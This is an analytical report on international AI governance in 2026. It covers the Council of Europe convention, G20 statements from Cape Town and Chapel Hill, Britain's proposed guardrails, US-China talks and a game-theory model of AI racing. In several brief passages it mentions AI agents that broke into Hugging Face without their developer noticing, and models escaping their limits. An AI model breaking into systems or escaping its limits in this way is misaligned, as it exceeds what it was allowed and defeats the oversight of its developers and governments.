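Brookings reports that the EU had also joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain coalition, less than two weeks before the Dialogue. This fits Viola's plans for supercomputers, new data centres and a "sovereign AI ecosystem", which all need chips. But the United States uses the coalition to stay ahead of China, while the EU was asking all countries to work together at the UN. Both choices make sense for a union that wants to set rules for AI and fears depending on others for the technology.

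### A rights treaty beyond the Union

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the best test of whether a rights-based approach can bind countries outside the EU. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with 46 member states including Britain, Turkey and Ukraine, and it let countries from other continents join the treaty. When the convention opened for signature in September 2024, Eunews reported that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had written that the EU's AI Act "goes global".

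The convention mainly requires countries to keep activities throughout an AI system's life consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, describes the convention's chapters on legal remedies, on managing risks and impacts, and on international cooperation and oversight. The convention is much less detailed than the AI Act and leaves each country to decide how to fulfil these duties.

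The convention has wide exceptions. Under Article 3, countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. It does not cover national defence at all. Some of the most serious threats to rights, such as secret surveillance, could therefore fall outside the convention.

Countries can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or address the risks through other suitable measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would use the AI Act.

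Support for the convention has shrunk at each step towards a binding commitment. It received 41 endorsements in 2024 but had only 21 signatories by June 2026, when Albania signed (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Israel and Uruguay, but not China, India or Russia. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament had first given its consent by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

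The convention will take effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Even if four more signatories ratified it this month, it could not take effect before April 2027.

The convention has not yet bound any country outside the EU, and it changes little for companies inside it, which must already comply with the AI Act. The United States looks very unlikely to ratify it while the administration rejects global governance of AI. Britain would be a better test of the convention's reach outside the EU, because it signed on the first day and has no AI statute of its own. To ratify, its government would have to decide how to protect people from companies' AI systems as well as from the state's, which its proposals on control mostly do not address.

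## The G20: one forum under three presidencies

The G20 shows how much a government's framing matters, because its membership stays much the same while the chair changes every year. South Africa led the group in 2025 and the United States in 2026, and Britain takes over later this month. The members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, so every actor compared here except the UN has a seat. The chair sets the agenda and steers the drafting. But members decide by consensus, and the group cannot compel them to act, as The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) points out.

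### Development first in Cape Town

South Africa's government convened a task force on AI "for Sustainable Development", and its chair published a summary of the discussions in Cape Town on 30 September 2025. The summary, G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), reports that participants wanted every nation to have a meaningful part in shaping AI, and wanted policies consistent with human rights. They welcomed two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. They also discussed deepfakes and the need for good datasets in indigenous and local languages.

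The most concrete item was the AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform through which G20 members would promote access to computing power, training, data and infrastructure on the continent. It relied on voluntary contributions, and the chair named no sums. The task force's summary, written before the United States took the chair, did not cover Britain's main concerns: keeping control of advanced systems, testing frontier models and reporting incidents.

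The document was a chair's statement, which a host issues on its own authority, often because members could not agree on a joint text. It commits no government to its contents, and readers cannot tell who objected to what. Two months later, G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg that linked AI to inclusive development, but the United States took no part, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Shortly before that summit, Bennett School (2025) found a sustained effort across several presidencies to build alternatives to technological nationalism, and asked whether the effort would survive an American administration that had broken with earlier multilateral approaches.

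### Innovation first in Chapel Hill

Under the American presidency, innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026 and agreed a joint statement by consensus, G20 (2026). The South African task force had not obtained ministers' consensus on a text. The statement is not binding, but every government present accepted every sentence, so critics can quote any line against any of them. However, the consensus rule also lets a single member keep a subject out.

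The consensus of "every government present" may not have included every G20 member. The G20 has 21 members, but the American hosts said 20 countries had agreed, and the ministers described themselves as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill". President Trump had said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit, which may explain both the count and the wording. If South Africa was absent, the consensus replaced its priorities without its agreement.

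The statement's centrepiece is a set of three principles, which G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) breaks down into 24 recommended measures:

1. **Advance discovery.** Governments should fund basic research, attract private investment and cut the paperwork for research grants.
2. **Speed up validation and commercialisation.** They should support real-world testing, buy new technology themselves and offer regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which officials suspend some rules.
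3. **Enable adoption.** They should apply the existing rules of each sector where appropriate, and write new ones only for problems that those rules cannot handle.

In Chapel Hill, the ministers also called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing emerging technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The South African chair had recorded that jurisdictions are "entitled to develop, adopt and regulate AI", but had tied this right to international law and paired it with a need for global cooperation. The ministers went beyond recognising a right to regulate and urged members to keep regulation national. They did support international cooperation elsewhere in their texts, twice describing it as voluntary.

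Development stayed on the G20's agenda under the American presidency, but in a different form. The South African text was about gaps between countries, while the American one is mostly about growth and skills within them. In a companion text, the AI Prosperity Objectives, G20 ministers listed nine aims, including apprenticeships, AI lessons in schools and training for people with little exposure to technology. Companies and universities are to support these aims voluntarily. The American statement mentions developing countries once, in a passage on intellectual property, and does not mention Africa or the United Nations. A student in Kenya might gain from either approach, though neither came with a budget. Only the South African approach treated the shortage of computing power in African countries as a problem for the G20.

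The ministers asked governments to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they regulate. This is a fair request, since patients may die while a hospital waits two years for a good diagnostic tool. But the ministers mentioned risk only in general terms, and did not ask governments to consider the harm from adopting a dangerous system too early.

Testing appears often in the Carolina Principles, mainly as a way to get products to market. Because supervised trials carry less risk, the ministers thought governments should consider approving them faster. They also hoped AI could reduce duplicate testing between trading partners. They did not propose testing frontier models for dangerous abilities before release, although Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had asked the meeting to set up safety tests, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI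 Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026).

The ministers' statement does not mention human control or AI incidents. It uses "trustworthy" nine times and "safety" once, in the passage on comparing test data. The ministers met about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they are very unlikely to have overlooked the subject.

Some press reports overstated the agreement. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report, said the principles call on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) added that they favour rules on demonstrated harms over rules on hypothetical ones. The text contains neither request. American officials had said beforehand that they would press for no new regulatory bodies, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang urged a focus on demonstrated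 harms in his remarks at the meeting. The United States obtained a preference for existing rules, which still lets a government set up an AI regulator if it finds a gap.

### The British guardrails against the Chapel Hill text

Britain also accepted the Chapel Hill text, and its government publishes the G20 statement on its website. Three months later, Burnham proposed his Manchester Compact. Comparing the compact's four guardrails with what the G20 has already agreed shows roughly how much he would have to add.

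| British guardrail | Nearest words in the Chapel Hill statement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None; "human-centric innovation" is the closest phrase | Any ability to monitor, correct or stop an AI system |
| Transparency | "transparent institutional accountability", for governments that use AI in public services | Any duty on developers to disclose risks or report incidents |
| Independent verification | "secure real-world testing and validation" | Outside experts, and any check on how developers manage risk |
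| AI for good | AI can "raise living standards" and improve public services | Protection against bad actors |

Only the last guardrail has a real counterpart, and it was already the least controversial. The phrases closest to the other three cover different subjects. For example, a city council that explains how it uses a chatbot meets the G20's idea of transparency, but nobody would learn from that explanation whether the chatbot's developer had lost control of a more capable model in the laboratory.

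Burnham could build on older G20 wording. In Chapel Hill the ministers acknowledged the group's 2019 AI Principles, which include robustness, security and safety. Presenting his guardrails as a way to put those principles into practice would be easier to defend than asking governments to reverse what they accepted in September.

### Why opponents could accept the same text

Speaking for the American hosts, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two explanations for the consensus. According to IANS, he said that governments sometimes "stay out of consensus to make a point", but that this time they had kept to the topics on the table. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), he said that the subject, innovation as a source of growth, "brought us together".

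Kratsios said that governments could apply the principles "within any legal system". If so, no government has to change its law to comply. The drafters achieved this with qualifications such as "where appropriate" and "taking into account national circumstances". Kratsios also said that drone deliveries had needed new rules because the existing aviation rules did not suit them. A European official could defend most of the AI Act by applying this American argument to frontier AI.

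China's account of the meeting has a different emphasis. Jiang Chenghua, the vice-minister of commerce, called for open source, multilateralism and a global governance system with broad consensus, Yicai reported. He also wanted a global system of standards that was "open, fair and non-discriminatory". In the Chapel Hill statement, ministers similarly endorsed standards that foster "open, fair, non-discriminatory, and transparent market competition". Chinese officials can read such words as an objection to American limits on technology sales, while American officials can read them as an objection to Chinese favouritism towards domestic companies.

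The text on supply chains also suited both countries. The ministers wanted to remove barriers such as compulsory technology transfer and unnecessary requirements to store data locally, which are long-standing American complaints about China. But they also promised to respect "applicable legal frameworks", so China can argue that its data laws are necessary.

The agreement did not reduce the rivalry. In the same week, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI, and Lutnick saw no reason to ease restrictions on chip exports. TechRepublic attributes China's signature to "tactical pragmatism rather than a shared philosophy", arguing that both powers gain from weak outside rules. That is plausible, but the sentence on sovereignty is enough to explain why China signed. China has always opposed outside interference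 in how states govern AI, so it gave up nothing by endorsing that principle in an American text.

The European Union had more reason to hesitate, because the hosts and their guests used the meeting to criticise its laws. Elon Musk told the ministers that new things should be "default legal as opposed to default illegal", and that Europe had this backwards. According to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, replied that the two sides often end up doing "very similar things anyway", with American safeguards coming from court cases and state laws. She added that the EU was working on its own framework for testing models before release and discussing it with G7 partners.

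Virkkunen had a point about the United States. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that the administration was debating a new regulator at home, modelled on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, while its diplomats pressed other countries not to create any. OpenAI's Sam Altman confirmed during the meeting that officials had reviewed the company's Astra model. The Chapel Hill text left out such reviews, although its main sponsor had already adopted them.

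These accounts suggest that the members agreed mainly to leave one another alone. Each could also find something it wanted, such as light regulation for the United States, fair standards for China, "risk-based" rules for the EU and skills for developing countries. Such an agreement is easy to reach but does little to help a chair who wants members to accept new obligations.

### Standards first, then a deal

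Burnham first described his plan in September, on his way to the UN General Assembly. He argued that Britain could be an "honest broker" of a worldwide agreement because of its ties to the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of its AI Security Institute (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also said he did not want to become a "doom-monger" and would reassure Trump that Britain's approach was measured.

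Chinese officials may doubt the claim to be neutral. On the same trip, Burnham announced that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Being close to Washington could help him win American support, but it makes him a less obvious mediator between the United States and its main rival.

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), whose headline refers to a "coalition of the willing", summarises POLITICO's report on the plan as it stood in early December. According to the report, Britain's first task will be to build consensus on technical standards, based on the four guardrails, for developing advanced AI. The obstacles POLITICO listed were American reservations, Chinese ambitions, warnings from technology companies and disagreements within the British government. Burnham admitted that he had at first needed persuading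 to put a separate AI minister in his cabinet.

The plan's most practical feature is that it separates standards from a formal deal, so companies can adopt a standard without waiting for 21 members to agree. If the AI Security Institute defined an AI incident and set a three-day deadline for reporting one, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could adopt that rule next spring, whatever the G20 decided. The White House Accord makes such standards more useful, since American companies must now hire auditors but have no common standard for what those auditors should check.

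Standards are also the part of the plan that fits best with what the G20 has already accepted. In the Carolina Principles, ministers backed international standards that focus on results and supported "voluntary, market-driven, and industry-led" ones. An American official could therefore endorse a British testing standard without appearing to accept global governance. But a company could abandon a voluntary standard as soon as it hurt the business, for example by keeping quiet about an embarrassing incident just before a product launch.

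A formal deal would add governments' promises to make companies comply. But even a strong Manchester text would depend on each member passing its own laws or attaching conditions to public contracts. The deal would be valuable because a government is more willing to burden its companies when its rivals have promised to do the same.

The summit in Miami is due to open on 14 December, and the American hosts want leaders there to formally adopt the Carolina Principles. If they do, Britain will begin its presidency just after leaders have committed to keeping AI policy national. It will have only about eleven months to get agreement on common guardrails before leaders meet in Manchester in November 2027. Barker notes that Burnham's timetable could change considerably, judging by his first four months in office.

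### The precedent of 2008

Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, did after the 2008 financial crisis. Brown hosted the group's leaders in London in April 2009. They created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, and supported stricter rules on how much capital banks must hold. An expert committee wrote those rules, known as Basel III, and governments then put them into national law.

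The parallel is somewhat persuasive because large AI developers, like large banks, are few and can harm people in countries that do not regulate them. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, told the G20 this August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). The precedent also supports starting with standards, because the board cannot legally bind its members and Basel III took effect only through national law.

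But the conditions that made agreement possible in 2009 are mostly missing. By then banks had failed and governments had spent enormous sums rescuing others, so leaders did not need a forecast to persuade them to act. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only after a crisis like that. The break-in at Hugging Face and the attack on Britain's benefits department were serious, but neither did comparable damage.

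American policy is another difference between the financial crisis and AI. The crisis began in the United States, and President George W. Bush convened the first G20 leaders' summit in Washington in November 2008. Banks that needed public money could not easily refuse new rules. AI companies, by contrast, are raising huge sums from private investors, and the American government regards their speed as a national advantage.

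Financial regulators had also been comparing banks' capital with their risky assets for decades, and their inspectors had a legal right to see the books. Nobody has an equivalent measure of whether a developer can control its model. The British institute's directors say that no known method ensures control, so any standard they write this winter will probably describe good procedures rather than set a safety level that a model must reach.

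Even with these advantages, reform was slow. G20 leaders endorsed Basel III in November 2010, 26 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and banks had until 2019 to comply fully. A similar schedule for AI would leave several generations of models without effective common rules.

### What Washington and Beijing would have to accept

American and Chinese institutions produce most notable AI models, so a smaller coalition of willing countries without the United States and China would cover few of the companies whose systems worry Burnham. *How the UK should push for safer AI*, from the think tank Chatham House, concludes that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the support of both countries (Krasodomski, 2026).

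The control guardrail is likely to win support if its wording stays general. Xi already calls for AI to remain under human control, and American companies have promised their government that they will monitor their models' alignment. A stricter version would be harder for both China and the United States to accept because developers cannot recall open-weight models. Chinese companies rely on releasing such models, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta asked the ministers in Chapel Hill not to restrict them.

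Transparency could start with incident reports, since the American task force is already building a system for companies to warn officials early. Deciding who else receives the warnings is difficult. A report that explains how a model escaped its limits may also reveal how to attack it, so the United States would hesitate to share the report with China. A compact could therefore require countries to share only basic facts, such as what kind of failure occurred and whether it might affect others.

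Independent verification looks the hardest. Anyone can already test a Chinese open-weight model without permission, so China would give up little by agreeing to checks on those models. But neither government is likely to let the other's experts inspect its companies' unreleased models. National auditors working to a common standard would be easier to accept, although each country would have to trust the other's auditors.

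The two governments also disagree about who should write the standard. The United States prefers industry, while Jiang said in Chapel Hill that the UN should be the main channel. A British draft that American companies had already adopted might look to China like another set of Western rules, and taking it to the UN would probably lose American support. Britain could ask an international standards body in which the United States and China already take part to adopt the text, but such bodies often take years to adopt a standard.

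Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has put an international agreement ahead of dedicated legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This makes the outcome more important for Britain. Either Washington or Beijing could block the compact by withholding consent until the Manchester summit, which would leave Britain with neither an agreement nor a law of its own.

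## The United States and China: talks between rivals

The United States and China, the two governments that could block Britain's compact, already hold talks about AI, though these have not produced a treaty. They have made one joint commitment on nuclear weapons, started a dialogue and promised a channel for reporting incidents. Their leaders may also have reached an understanding on military AI in November 2026, but the only detailed account of it comes from an American official.

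### From Lima to Washington

The two governments made their firmest but narrowest agreement on 16 November 2024, when President Joe Biden met Xi in Lima and they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily disown it. But the commitment doesn't cover the software that informs the decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false alarm from an AI warning system would still be in control in the sense the two leaders meant.

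Officials had held one round of AI talks in Geneva that May, and the Biden administration never held a second. Talks resumed in September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the September talks the countries' first AI dialogue, though they were only the first under Trump.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of what they had agreed on AI, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments set up a dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits" and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange was due by November.

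The American and Chinese versions are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters mainly because Washington had claimed a shared position that Beijing's text did not support.

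Before the summit, on 24 September, Trump had similarly written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). The same day, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The incident channel could be the most useful result of the September visit. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Chinese officials would need to know within hours whether the break-in was an accident or an attack by the American government. A call through the channel might prevent retaliation if they believed what they were told.

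Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. An AI channel needs a similarly concrete trigger, such as one country's AI agents entering the other's critical infrastructure. The channel also depends on companies noticing what their agents are doing, and OpenAI failed to notice in July.

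A call during a crisis also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. His refusal supports the argument in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the two governments should get into the habit of talking before they face an emergency.

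### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. China's readout, its own account of the meeting, appears in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) includes Trump's remarks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more in a television interview the next day, reported in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

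| Subject | What Trump and Bessent said | What the Chinese readout says |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Trump: the leaders agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed | Nothing under that name; Xi calls for "communication and coordination" on safety risks |
| Human control | Bessent: a limit on autonomy in "major military actions" | Xi: the countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
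| Military decisions | Bessent: both leaders agreed that humans should "always be involved" | Nothing |
| Whose position it is | Both leaders' | Xi's |

The last row matters most because, on a strict reading, the Chinese readout records a proposal on AI by Xi, while the American remarks describe an agreement. The Chinese drafters wrote that "the two sides agreed" to prepare an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but they attributed the sentence on AI to Xi alone. They also reported Trump's remarks on Taiwan and bilateral ties, but none of his remarks on AI.

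Bessent's understanding on military decisions appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). He could still be right despite its absence from the Chinese readout, because governments leave a lot out of readouts and China may not want to discuss limits on its armed forces in public.

Sources differ even on the wording of the best-known phrase. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) has "minimum guardrails", while Thorbecke has "joint guardrails". Joint guardrails would be rules that both countries follow together, whereas each country could adopt minimum ones separately. Trump gave no details that would settle the question, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that, on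 the day of the meeting, he opposed worldwide rules.

### What an unwritten understanding can and cannot do

An unwritten understanding can change what governments do. A leader can order the armed forces to follow it at once, and can privately accept terms that would be embarrassing to sign. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration privately assured the Soviet Union that it would remove American missiles from Turkey, and it did so by the following spring. The promise worked partly because Soviet leaders knew exactly which missiles it covered and could check whether they were gone.

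The Shenzhen understanding has neither advantage. In one interview Bessent described its scope in three different ways: "any military decisions" that AI makes, autonomy in "major military actions", and the launch of a "major military operation". If a general ordered an attack and drones then chose their own targets, that would break the broadest version but comply with the narrowest. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" in the Lima statement, because an officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour without examining them is involved but not in control.

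Neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping humans in charge of its military AI. A drone whose operator approves every strike can look identical to one that selects targets by itself, and a software update could remove the operator's role overnight. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

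Without a text, each government could sincerely believe that the other had broken the understanding. A future president could say it never existed, and a Chinese officer who read only the public readout would find no instruction about military decisions. Officials could fix much of this by adding one agreed sentence, with a definition of "major", to the action plan the leaders have already ordered.

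### Restrictions in the same weeks

A new American rule on chips took effect on the day the leaders met. Chinese AI companies had been getting computing power from Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they did not have to import the hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

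The word "significant" excludes data centres that supply only a little, and a company can still apply for a licence. China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, although Bessent said it had ordered few. But the rule could hurt the best Chinese laboratories. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses foreign computing entirely.

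China had proposed its own restrictions on 16 October. The draft would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes what it covers and exempts:

- Deploying a restricted model overseas would need permission.
- Foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface.
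- Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or research papers, would be exempt.
- New open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process.

The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The proposal already requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list replaces it, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

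The United States now restricts remote access to chips because renting a chip is nearly as useful to a Chinese laboratory as owning one. But China would leave remote access to its models open, because a foreign customer who queries a model over the internet never obtains the model itself. A Brazilian bank could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model online, but the developer would need permission to install it in the bank's own data centre.

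In Washington and Shenzhen, the two governments promised nothing about competition, so neither measure breaks a promise made there. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and hand-holding while the dispute over chips continued. Bessent argued that competition would not affect the military understanding, and that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

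The restrictions could still make a broader agreement harder. If American negotiators proposed a limit on training very large models, Chinese officials might see this as another attempt to preserve the American lead. If China asked for easier access to chips in return, American officials might conclude that it cared more about getting chips than about safety.

### Why both sides might race when neither wants to

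Two governments can end up racing even if both would prefer not to, as this example with illustrative numbers shows. "Restraint" means delaying a more capable model until it passes agreed safety tests, and "racing" means going ahead regardless. In each cell, the first number is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China restrains | China races |
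|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 4 to each, but a government that restrains alone gets 0 because the other takes the lead. If a government thinks the other will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two governments that each put the chance at 60 percent would both race and get 2 each, instead of the 4 each would get from mutual restraint.

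Verification changes the choice if it lets each side detect a race early enough to respond. A side that races while the other restrains then loses its head start and gets 2 instead of 3, while the side that restrained gets 1 instead of 0. Racing is now worth 2 whatever the other side does, and restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*). The confidence a government needs that the other will restrain falls from two-thirds to one-third, so the same pair would both restrain.

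Now suppose that the United States would rather win than share restraint, so racing alone is worth 5 to it instead of 3. Without verification, it does better by racing whatever China does, because 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 0. China can work this out, so it will race too. Both get 2, which leaves the United States worse off than if it could have made a believable promise of restraint. More talks or warmer relations would not help, because China would be right to doubt that promise.

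Good enough verification could still help. If China shows restraint and has a probability *d* of catching an American race in time, racing is worth 5 − 3*d* to the United States, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint once *d* is above one-third. Verification has to be better the more a government wants to win. If winning were worth 10, China would need a better than three-in-four chance of catching the race in time.

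It is hard to know which version is closer to reality. The White House's aim of dominance suggests that it prefers winning, and China's leaders may privately feel the same. But the value of winning also depends on whether the winner could control what it had built. An official who takes loss of control seriously would put the value of racing alone well below 5, perhaps below zero. A government's framing therefore helps determine whether an agreement is possible.

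Real governments also choose repeatedly, so one that cheats may lose the chance to make later agreements. Companies do most of the racing, and they sometimes don't tell their governments everything they know.

### How far arms control is a guide

The argument for narrow agreements draws on the cold war. The United States and the Soviet Union installed a hotline in 1963, less than a year after the missile crisis, and banned most nuclear tests that summer. In 1972 they limited some of their missiles and agreed not to interfere with the satellites each used to count the other's missiles. They did this while backing opposite sides in Vietnam, so the agreements did not require trust or friendship. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that analysts see AI similarly, as a shared risk despite the competition.

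Sceptics reply that AI is much harder to count than nuclear weapons. Satellites can see missile silos, which stay in place. They can also find large data centres, but they cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or serving a shopping website. People can copy a finished model in hours. Countries also have more to gain from winning in AI, because a leading model could strengthen a country's whole economy as well as its army, while nuclear weapons earn no money.

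China also has less experience with arms control than the Soviet Union had. It has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, and it suspended arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Four months later it agreed to the Lima statement, which suggests that a narrow commitment is possible even when wider talks fail. Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin also discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen, at their countries' first three-way talks. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) said the meeting might become "a quickly forgotten photo op".

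The sceptics are right that any general limit on AI development would need good verification, which nobody has yet shown how to provide between rivals. Chips are the most promising place to start, because advanced ones are scarce, expensive and use a lot of power. The new American rule already requires someone to establish who is using a data centre's computing power, and inspectors would need similar records. But the United States collects that information to hold China back, so China has little reason to help improve the method.

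Some measures need much less verification than others because a government gains little by cheating on them. Each government has reasons to keep nuclear launch decisions away from machines, whatever the other does. Each also benefits from explaining an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack, although it may be tempted to hide an embarrassing one. Limits on military autonomy are more difficult because a drone that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. The incident channel is therefore a better next step than a broad promise on guardrails, and the two governments could start by agreeing on a list of events that require a call.

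## Evidence on whether shared words become shared action

The United States and China could agree on which AI incidents require a phone call without agreeing on why AI is dangerous. Researchers disagree about how useful such agreements are and whether governments already agree on more than that.

Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, sees governments as sharing a core agenda, with the G7's approach resting on converging principles of risk-based regulation, trustworthiness and transparency. He leads University of Toronto research that tracks whether G7 and G20 members keep their promises, and concludes that what leaders promise at summits "their governments then do back home".

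Sceptics think governments share mostly vocabulary. CSIS, for example, described the UN resolution behind the Global Dialogue as a "minimum common denominator" that reflects persistent disagreement about substance. An intermediate position is that governments can agree on measures while disagreeing about the reasons for them.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "incompletely theorised agreement" in the 1990s to describe parties agreeing on a measure for different reasons. He noticed that judges often agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about the theory behind it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is a well-known international example because its drafters agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

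Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021, hoping to bring together researchers who concentrate on AI's present harms and those who worry about much more capable systems. They recommended setting a dispute aside when nobody is likely to settle it soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is AI-generated disinformation. People who want to protect today's elections from it can support the same rules as people who think a society that can't agree on facts will be bad at handling dangerous AI.

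Governments could do the same with incident reports, where one reporting rule could serve several purposes. Britain wants to hear when a developer loses control of a model, American officials want early warning of hacks, and a country without frontier companies may want to know which products to avoid.

The objection is that such agreements break when keeping them requires a sacrifice. If a report revealed a flaw that would take four months to fix, governments would have to choose between safety and speed, and each would decide based on the reasons it had set aside when it agreed.

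Stix and Maas treat these agreements as a stopgap and accept that they can be brittle, because the parties may not know in advance where their agreement ends. They also warn against agreeing only on vague principles, such as that developers should be responsible. Agreement of that kind discourages open argument without producing a policy. Much of what governments accepted in New Delhi and Chapel Hill has this weakness.

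### What comparisons of texts can show

The best-known attempt to measure agreement on AI principles is a 2019 study by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. They collected 84 sets of AI guidelines from public bodies, companies and other organisations, labelled the passages that stated an ethical principle, and grouped the labels under 11 headings. No principle appeared in all 84 sets. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

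The three researchers also found that the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain, and none came from an individual African or South American country. The study therefore found a common vocabulary among mostly rich countries.

More recent studies look beyond principles. For example, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* examines legal measures, and *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* examines African strategies. These studies come closer to governments' actual priorities, but they cover too few countries to show whether governments worldwide are converging.

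Comparing the same group's texts over time is more revealing. Kirton classified the AI commitments that G7 leaders made at two summits in Canada. In 2018, 21 of 24 dealt with risks (88 percent), but in 2025 only eight of 47 did (17 percent). President Trump endorsed both texts. Kirton's risk category is broad. The 21 must include several commitments on job training or on involving women in AI, so the real fall may be smaller. Singh and colleagues' count of references to AI safety in the summit declarations also shows a decline.

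If governments do share an agenda on AI, its content evidently changed a good deal in a few years. That change fits better with leaders adopting whatever emphasis suits the moment than with their holding a stable set of core priorities.

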